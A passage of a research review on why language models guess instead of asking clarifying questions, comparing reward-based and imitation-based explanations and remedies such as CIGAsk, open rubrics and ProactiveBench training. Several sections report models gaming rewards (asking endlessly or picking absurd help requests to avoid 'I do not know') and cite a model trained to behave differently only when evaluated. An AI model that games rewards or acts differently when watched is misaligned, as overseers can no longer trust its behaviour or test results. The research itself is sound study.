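The faulty recommendations show that ratings taken at the end of a conversation can also be misleading. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty response when the fault was in a part of the plan they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was in another part. Being asked seems to have made them check less carefully. Raters may therefore go from undervaluing questions to overvaluing them unless they also learn whether the final answer was correct.

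*VADER* (Ahn, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested most directly whether asking for help makes a robot seem less capable. Nineteen volunteers watched a robot try to clear a table in an office kitchen with two chairs blocking its way. In one version it asked the volunteer for help, and in the other it didn't. The researchers found no significant difference in ratings of success or trust. This is weak reassurance, because the robot that asked always finished the task and the other one failed, yet the volunteers didn't rate the first significantly more successful. A study that missed so large a difference could easily have missed a loss of perceived competence. The robot that asked also took three to four times as long, which may have cancelled out some of the credit for finishing.

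### Does the rater's reason matter?

Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models in Dialogue* that human labelling rewards models for sounding human, even when the result is inaccurate. For example, during the training of LaMDA, an earlier Google model, "I don't know" often received negative feedback when someone asked the model to name its favourite island. A made-up preference would have sounded more human, but a language model has no favourite island in the ordinary sense.

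The example shows how a human expectation can get into a reward, but the expectation is more about good conversation than competence. Not having a favourite island doesn't make anyone look ignorant, and the raters may just have found the reply dull.

A simple reply to the argument about norms is that training uses only the score. Suppose one rater rejects a question because it looks ignorant, and another rejects it because they can't see its benefit. The model receives the same signal from both. If the two raters agree on every pair of responses, training on either one's ratings will produce the same model, so anyone predicting its behaviour can ignore their reasons.

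But raters who mark down questions for different reasons probably wouldn't agree on every pair of responses. A rater who can't see what asking leads to has reason to mark down any question, while one who objects to displays of ignorance should be harder on "What does this abbreviation stand for?" than on "Which records do you mean?" Training on the second rater's scores could produce a model that asks freely about the user's wishes but bluffs about gaps in its own knowledge. Researchers could look for this rating pattern in existing preference data by sorting rejected questions by what they reveal about the asker, as long as the responses they compare are otherwise equally good.

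### An experiment with four cells

Researchers would have to vary both the training text and the reward to separate their effects. They could pretrain two small models from scratch. One corpus would keep the passages in which knowledgeable speakers, such as doctors and support technicians, ask a question before answering. The other would replace those passages with different text on the same subjects, so that both corpora contained about as much information on medicine and computing.

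Copies of each model would then go through reinforcement learning under one of two scoring rules. In the first, a program scores the model's first reply, so a question earns zero. In the second, the program scores the model only after a simulated user has replied and the model has finished the job. Finally, all four models would receive the same underspecified requests from a user who always answers questions.

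| Experts' questions in the pretraining text | When the program scores | If only incentives matter | If only imitation matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | After the user's reply | Asks often | Asks often | Asks most |
| Kept | At once | Asks rarely | Asks often | Asks sometimes |
| Removed | After the user's reply | Asks often | Asks rarely | Asks sometimes |
| Removed | At once | Asks rarely | Asks rarely | Asks least |

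The two middle rows matter most because the incentive and imitation explanations make opposite predictions there. If both causes contribute, comparing those rows would also show which has the larger effect at the strengths the researchers chose. No published study appears to have run this experiment. Zhang and colleagues changed how a model's questions were scored, but not its pretraining data.

The third row is harder to interpret because reinforcement learning can't reward questions that a model never tries. A model that had seen no experts ask might never ask either, even if incentives were the main cause of guessing in ordinary models. Researchers could avoid this problem by starting a small, fixed share of training attempts in all four cells with a question.

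A third corpus that keeps the experts' questions and removes an equal number asked by novices would help distinguish the two versions of the imitation explanation. If models learn only how common questions are, removing either group's questions should reduce asking by about the same amount. If they learn that competent people don't ask, removing the experts' questions should reduce it more.

Because a program does the scoring, the four cells would not test whether raters pass on a human norm against asking questions. To test that, researchers could replace the program with two rating models, one pretrained on each of the original corpora, and have them compare first replies. They would pair each rating model with each of the models in training. If raters pass on a norm from their own text, a model should learn to ask less under the rater whose corpus left out experts' questions, even if the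 model's own corpus included plenty of them.

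## Which remedies follow from each explanation, and what have they achieved?

Developers can try remedies before anyone knows why models guess. Remedies based on the incentive explanation change how developers grade tests or what they reward in training, while those based on the imitation explanation change the training text, the model's character or the prompt.

### Stating the penalty in the question

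Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric evaluations, in which graders tell the model in each question how they will score errors and abstentions. Test designers have traditionally penalised wrong answers when scoring, without telling the test-taker. An open rubric might add that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. Offering partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. A model could then guess on one test and abstain on another, as students do when they know an exam's marking rules. The researchers want to add such rubrics to existing benchmarks because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

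They tried the idea with four models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model was tested with and without a safeguard, which was to answer twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Same, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 46 | 55 |
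| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's plain accuracy score by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who chose by accuracy would drop it. When the scoring included a stated penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score by 3 to 12 points.

Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it. When the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it, the safeguard still helped all four models, and GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 28. Mentioning the penalty in the question also raised scores without the safeguard, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, with no extra training. These models could evidently hold back more when they knew that errors would be penalized.

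The researchers also report that a different version of the safeguard helps under an open rubric with no penalty, where the question tells the model to make its best guess. In this version, the model picks the better of its two answers when they disagree, instead of abstaining. The gains were only one or two points, and because the safeguard changed, the result doesn't show that one technique works best under every rule.

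Telling a model to guess can be just as effective. When told in the question that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. But Moon's open models hardly reacted when the value of abstaining changed, so the remedy may depend on how well a model follows instructions.

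Even the four larger models didn't react strongly enough to the stated penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under an open rubric might not carry over to ordinary requests.

The experiment tested abstaining, not asking, because SimpleQA has no user to reply. But a rubric could also deduct points for questions, for example by telling the agent that it may ask the user one question for a penalty of 0.1 points. In the customer records example, archiving would still earn 0.6 on average, while asking and then doing the right thing would earn 0.9. If models respond to a stated penalty for questions as they did to a stated penalty for errors, they should ask much more often. The agents in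 HiL-Bench are a reason to doubt this prediction, because they asked too little even when guessing was hopeless.

### Paying for useful questions

A new benchmark affects a model only if developers train towards it, whereas a new reward acts on the model directly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a reward of this kind, called CIGAsk, which they used to train small Qwen2.5 models. In one of their examples, a user looks at a company's financial table and asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table has figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, and the correct answer is 73,260. Training on such a request works like this:

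1. The model makes five separate attempts. In each one it can think, ask up to three questions, and answer.
2. If it asks something, GPT-4o plays the user. GPT-4o knows what the user meant, but its instructions forbid it to reveal figures or to volunteer anything the model didn't ask about. "Which period are you asking about?" gets the date. "Could you provide more context?" gets nothing new.
3. A frozen reference model, which the training never updates, estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted. The difference determines the credit for the question.
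4. When the model answers, it earns points for how closely its answer matches the correct one, plus or minus a bonus for having asked at the right time.

The credit in the third step depends on the change in log-likelihood:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{without reply})$$

Suppose the reference model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.3 without the reply and 0.9 with a reply that states the year. The gain is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the reply only repeats the original request, the probability stays near 0.3 and the gain is about 0. CIGAsk caps the gain at 2 and the loss at 0.5, then compares each question with the others from the same batch of attempts. A vague question therefore scores lower than a precise one, even if both are well timed.

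The gain can reward only questions that the model actually asks, so CIGAsk needs the bonus to make it ask at all. Human annotators have labelled each request as ambiguous or clear, and the bonus depends on the label:

| Request | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking earns 0.6 more than not asking when a request is ambiguous and 0.3 less when it is clear, so the bonus encourages asking about ambiguous requests more strongly than it discourages asking about clear ones.

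Li and colleagues tested the result mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. They also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
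| Prompt to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning on example dialogues | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Then final answer and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Then final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus taught the model when to ask, and the gain made its questions more useful. The gain mattered even more in the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. Without the gain, that model asked about as often, but its answers after a question were almost always wrong. Removing the bonus roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. The model often wrote a question and then answered it itself without waiting for the user.

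Because most requests are clear, a model that asks about 26% of the clear ones will ask many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so out of 1,000, the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About 61% of its clarifying questions would be needless. The same recipe produced far fewer needless questions with Google's Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. At those rates, about five in six of its clarifying questions would be worthwhile.

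All these figures come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The method also depends on users giving sensible replies. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model simulated the user, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. The researchers checked eight of the simulated replies by hand, and seven contradicted what the user was supposed to want. Real users aren't usually that unreliable, but some give vague or mistaken replies, and the researchers didn't train or test with real people.

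Retraining with the same recipe also worked on two other collections of questions. On ambiguous trivia from AmbigQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose to 51.1%, from 10.9% after fine-tuning. This shows that the recipe works on different material, but not that a model trained on one kind of request will ask about another. To test that, the researchers gave the PACIFIC-trained model two sets of trivia it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one and 9.4% in the other, which they take as a sign that it doesn't ask needlessly.

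The 9.4% may also mean that the model asked too rarely. Those questions come from Natural Questions, which AmbigQA also draws on, and annotators had marked more than half of Su and Cardie's AmbigQA sample as ambiguous. If the proportion here was similar, the model missed most of the ambiguous questions. The clarifying questions it did ask were sensible, such as which year's Oscars a user meant by "this month". It may have learned to ask confidently about financial tables but only occasionally about anything else.

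### When asking pays too well

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that process images as well as text. The models were given questions that a user could make answerable by doing something simple, such as moving a block that hides an object, turning a product around or adding lines to a sketch. The model needs a better view rather than a clearer instruction, but it can still guess, abstain or ask. In the main test, the model picked from a menu containing four possible answers, "I do not know" and one or more suitable requests for help. Each request brought a new image.

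When the models saw a clear image from the start, they were right 79.8% of the time. When they had to ask for one, their accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points. For objects hidden behind blocks, it fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. The researchers had removed questions whose answers the models could often guess from the first image, so the drop is probably larger than it would be in everyday use.

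Some models asked for help more often than others, but a high rate of asking is poor evidence that a model has noticed what is missing. De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible requests on the menu with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a drawing. Three of the six models they examined mostly stopped choosing requests. The other three kept choosing them, and one did so more often than before, in 49% of cases instead of 37%, apparently because it would choose almost any option over "I do not know".

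The researchers then trained two of the models with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1, a suitable request for help earned a fixed amount $r$, and anything else earned 0. Each training attempt ended after one response, so a request earned $r$ whether or not it would have led to the right answer. A model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right should then ask whenever

$$r > p$$

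With $r = 0.5$, the model should ask when it is less than 50% sure. With $r = 1$, asking always scores at least as well as answering, so it has no reason to answer unless it is certain.

Qwen2.5-VL 3B behaved almost exactly as this arithmetic predicts. Its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4% with $r = 0.5$ and to 38.6% with $r = 0.75$, while it made about one request per question. With $r = 1$, it made 15.1 requests per question and rarely answered. On questions about videos, its accuracy was 55.6% with $r = 0.75$ and 5.4% with $r = 1$. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral 7B, did much better with $r = 1$. It made 3.7 requests per question, and its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 40.7%. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward setting that works for one model will work for another.

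Training recovered only part of the performance the models lost when images were unclear. With clear images, Qwen scored 81.2% and LLaVA 75.1%. The best published settings closed about 39% of the gap to these scores for Qwen and 51% for LLaVA.

Both models were trained only on sketches and cropped photographs, but they also improved, unevenly, on the five other kinds of problem. Qwen's accuracy more than quadrupled on the video questions but rose only from 0% to 13.6% on objects hidden behind blocks, although the model recognised every one of those objects when it could see them. The menu may also have helped, because the trained models only had to recognise a suitable request rather than think of one.

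### A second model that does the asking

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and train a separate small model, called a clarifier, to ask questions for it. The agent handles customer-service requests through actions such as looking up orders and changing bookings. After each action, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the simulated user a question or stays silent.

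Its reward resembles the gain in CIGAsk, but it measures how much an exchange raises the probability of a text stating the user's whole goal, rather than a single answer. Asking nothing earns 0 and an unhelpful exchange can earn less, so unlike CIGAsk, the method doesn't need labels showing which requests are ambiguous. Both methods need a strict simulated user. If the simulator revealed the goal in response to any question, the clarifier could earn the reward by asking something generic.

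Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier only on retail tasks, then tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. For comparison, they trained another clarifier with a reward from a language model that judged the quality of each question.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Clarifications per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
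| Trained on a judge's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Both rewards worked equally well on retail tasks, but on airline tasks the agent did worse with the clarifier rewarded by a judge than with no clarifier. A plausible reason is that a judge rewards questions that sound good, and the questions that sound good may help with retail tasks but not with airline tasks. The information-gain clarifier asked fewer questions and improved results on both. The test was small, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the retail gain amounts to about two tasks and the judge-rewarded clarifier's airline loss to about three, averaged over three runs. Across five agents, the researchers report an average improvement of 3.7% with information gain, with only 0.3 extra steps.

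The two methods use different models as the scorer. Deng and colleagues use the model in training to estimate its own uncertainty, while CIGAsk uses a frozen model. When Li and colleagues let the current model score its own questions, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. They argue that the measure drifts because every update to the model also changes the scorer. Deng and colleagues' clarifier improved without a frozen scorer, so one isn't always necessary, but the tasks differ too much to show when it is.

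CIGAsk's labels are a practical obstacle, since few collections of real requests have them. They also record the annotators' idea of what is ambiguous, and Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on them may treat users unevenly if those users phrase things differently. *CLAIM* generates labels automatically. Several language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are:

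$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If six of ten models archived the customer records and four deleted them, $E$ would be about 0.67 with natural logarithms. That is above CLAIM's threshold of 0.45, so this measure would mark the request as one to ask about.

However, models that learned the same habits from the same text might all choose "archive", and then $E$ would be 0 even though the user wanted the records deleted. CLAIM partly guards against this by asking another model whether the request lacks something essential, and a third model decides if the two signals conflict. Those models could make the same mistake, too.

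### Changing what the model imitates

If models rarely ask clarifying questions because their training text contains few of them, developers could add text in which competent people ask, such as transcripts of doctors, technicians and accountants at work. The frequency version of the imitation explanation predicts that any text in which helpers ask more questions would work, but the face-saving version predicts that it matters who asks, because the model has to learn that experts can ask without losing standing.

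Developers may be able to teach a behaviour by describing it, without showing examples. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, a model was trained on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when someone is evaluating it, and it began to do so. Similarly, training a model on documents that describe an assistant who always checks before deleting anything might make the model more likely to check.

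Marks and colleagues recommend adding descriptions of good AI role models to training data for this sort of reason. Their evidence concerns traits such as language, coding style and malice, so it is a prediction that these descriptions would also affect whether models ask clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues' work on self-image is more relevant because it changed how readily models chose "I don't know", but it didn't measure clarifying questions either.

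Training on example dialogues has been tested directly, with mixed results. After supervised fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' models asked about everything. CIGAsk's training also began with supervised fine-tuning, on about 1,300 dialogues that Li and colleagues selected to teach clarification, but after this stage the model asked no questions on PACIFIC. It must still have asked occasionally when it tried more varied responses during reinforcement learning, or there would have been no questions to reward. A modest number of examples can apparently lead a model to ask sometimes without making a question its most likely response.

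Examples in the prompt did little better in ProactiveBench. After seeing one successful conversation about a hidden object, models tended to copy it without recognizing why it included a request for help. They usually either repeated the answer from the example or kept requesting help until they ran out of steps.

If models guess because they imitate human face-saving, developers could address this by training a character that treats asking as part of competence. Someone who asks a specific question, such as "Delete or archive?", and then does a careful job looks like a good professional, but repeated requests for "more details" make a person look lost. If the persona selection model is right, training examples should show skilled work after each question, because poor work at that point could teach the model to act like a confused trainee. Anthropic has combined this kind of character training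 with a reward for pausing, so its results don't show how much the character training contributed.

The same theory suggests changing the *request* in training tasks where guessing earns the reward. This technique, called inoculation prompting, kept models trained on insecure code from becoming broadly malicious. A programming task with nobody to consult could begin, "No one can answer questions, so use your best judgement." A model that completed the task without asking would then be following instructions rather than bluffing. Here too, the published result concerns malice, and the technique's effect on whether models ask questions is a prediction.

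### Telling the model that questions are welcome

Prompting is the easiest remedy to try, and researchers have tested how several prompts affect asking. Shaikh and colleagues wrote theirs after reading 160 cases in which a human supporter had checked or shown understanding and GPT-3.5 had not. In the prompt, they told the model to ask clarifying questions when necessary, use follow-up questions to continue the conversation, and show empathy by acknowledging what the other person had said.

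| Emotional support | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| Agreement with people on follow-ups (κ × 100) | 36.4 | 12.5 | 26.4 |
| Turns with a clarifying question | 3.05% | 0% | 1.16% |
| Agreement with people on clarifying (κ × 100) | 48.5 | 0 | −1.65 |

With the prompt, the model went from asking too few follow-up questions to asking 50% more than people did. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that prompting increases the number of questions but does little to improve where they occur. That seems too harsh for follow-ups, since agreement with people more than doubled and the margins of error around the two figures don't overlap.

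For clarifying questions, their conclusion holds, but the negative figure sounds worse than it is. At these rates, the formula gives about −1.7 if none of the model's questions fell where a person had asked one. The model asked only about a dozen questions in roughly 1,000 turns, and random placement would have produced less than one match. So the prompt led the model to ask a few clarifying questions, but there is no sign that it asked them in the right places.

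Without such a prompt, GPT-3.5-instruct, an older OpenAI model trained by an earlier procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of turns, close to the human rate. Its agreement with people was 22.2, almost as good as the newer model's with the prompt. But it hardly ever asked clarifying questions, so going back to that procedure wouldn't solve the problem either.

Other prompts have also led models to ask at the wrong times. In Li and colleagues' test, an untrained model with the option to ask did so more often for clear requests than for ambiguous ones. In ProactiveBench, hints such as "moving the occluding object might reveal what is behind it" raised accuracy by 8.3 points to 25.8%, no better than picking at random. In 16.0% of cases, the models kept making requests until the test stopped them.

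In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' programming tests, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions when the prompt permitted it, but even an insistent prompt didn't change Qwen3-Coder's behavior. A prompt can evidently bring out an ability that a model already has from training, but it doesn't reliably create one.

### Why a working reward doesn't reveal the cause

If developers train a model that never asks until it asks about 87% of ambiguous requests, they still don't know why it was silent. Reinforcement learning strengthens a high-scoring response whether an earlier reward had weakened it or the pretraining text had seldom contained it. CIGAsk's bonus also rewards questions and penalizes silence, rather than just removing an obstacle to asking, and that much pressure could overcome a habit of almost any origin.

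Likewise, if training a model on documents made it ask more questions, that wouldn't prove that earlier documents had made it ask fewer. Berglund and colleagues' model answered in German after being trained on text that said it did, but this doesn't show that earlier text had made it avoid German.

A more informative test would remove only the suspected cause, and one of CIGAsk's reduced versions comes close. It let the simulated user reply and rewarded only the final answer, so asking a question no longer meant a score of zero but earned no direct reward. The model asked clarifying questions on 8.7% of ambiguous requests, up from none. If the zero score for questions had been the only thing holding the model back, one might have expected a larger rise.

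This is only weak evidence against the incentive explanation, because the training had few questions to reward, and 300 training steps may not undo a habit that much longer training produced. Researchers could learn more by teaching a base model and its finished version the same conversation format, then training both with the same reward. If the finished version needed far more training to reach the same rate of asking, post-training probably suppressed questions.

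### What a wrong diagnosis would cost

If rewards are the main cause and developers change only the model's character, later training could gradually undo the change, because pass-or-fail tasks with nobody to reply would still penalize every question. This is a prediction, and the nearest observations are that preference optimization worsened the timing of questions in Shaikh and colleagues' models, and that reinforcement learning lowered Tülu's abstention rate by one or two points. Nobody had first trained a character that liked to ask questions in either case, so these results don't show how long such a character would last.

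Developers could reduce the risk by doing the character training last, but this might make the model ask needlessly in automated jobs. They could also add the inoculating instruction to every task that has no user. However, that might teach the model to ask unless the prompt forbids it, and many real prompts for automated jobs don't specify whether anyone is there.

The opposite mistake would be to change only the reward when the main cause is imitation. The model might then learn to ask in the situations that earned the reward and keep guessing elsewhere. The evidence for this is mixed. The clarifier that learned from a judge helped on retail tasks but hurt on airline tasks, and the CIGAsk model asked little about unfamiliar trivia. However, Deng and colleagues' information-gain clarifier also helped on airline tasks, and De Min and colleagues' models improved on five kinds of problem they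 had never trained on.

Wide transfer wouldn't rule out imitation, either. On Marks and colleagues' account, rewarding a model for asking in one setting should make it more like a character who asks, and so it should ask more in other settings too. The frequency version fits better with the prediction that a new reward will affect only the tasks used in training, because a model that has learned only how often people ask in each setting is less likely to ask more in other settings.

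Some models guess because they don't notice what is missing, so developers could also be wrong to blame either training incentives or imitated face-saving. Encouraging such a model to ask produces questions in the wrong places. Researchers have observed this in the untrained model that asked more about clear requests than ambiguous ones, and in the models that chose absurd requests for help. Users then have to answer unnecessary questions, and they may start replying without reading them.

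The remedies also differ in how much time and computing they take. A new prompt or an open rubric takes a few sentences. For a 7-billion-parameter model, CIGAsk took about an hour and a half of fine-tuning, then about 22 hours of reinforcement learning on eight high-end processors. Changing the pretraining text means training a new model, or at least continuing to train an old one on a great deal of extra material. A developer could therefore learn within a day that the prompt was not the cause, but would need the most time and computing to learn the same about the pretraining corpus.
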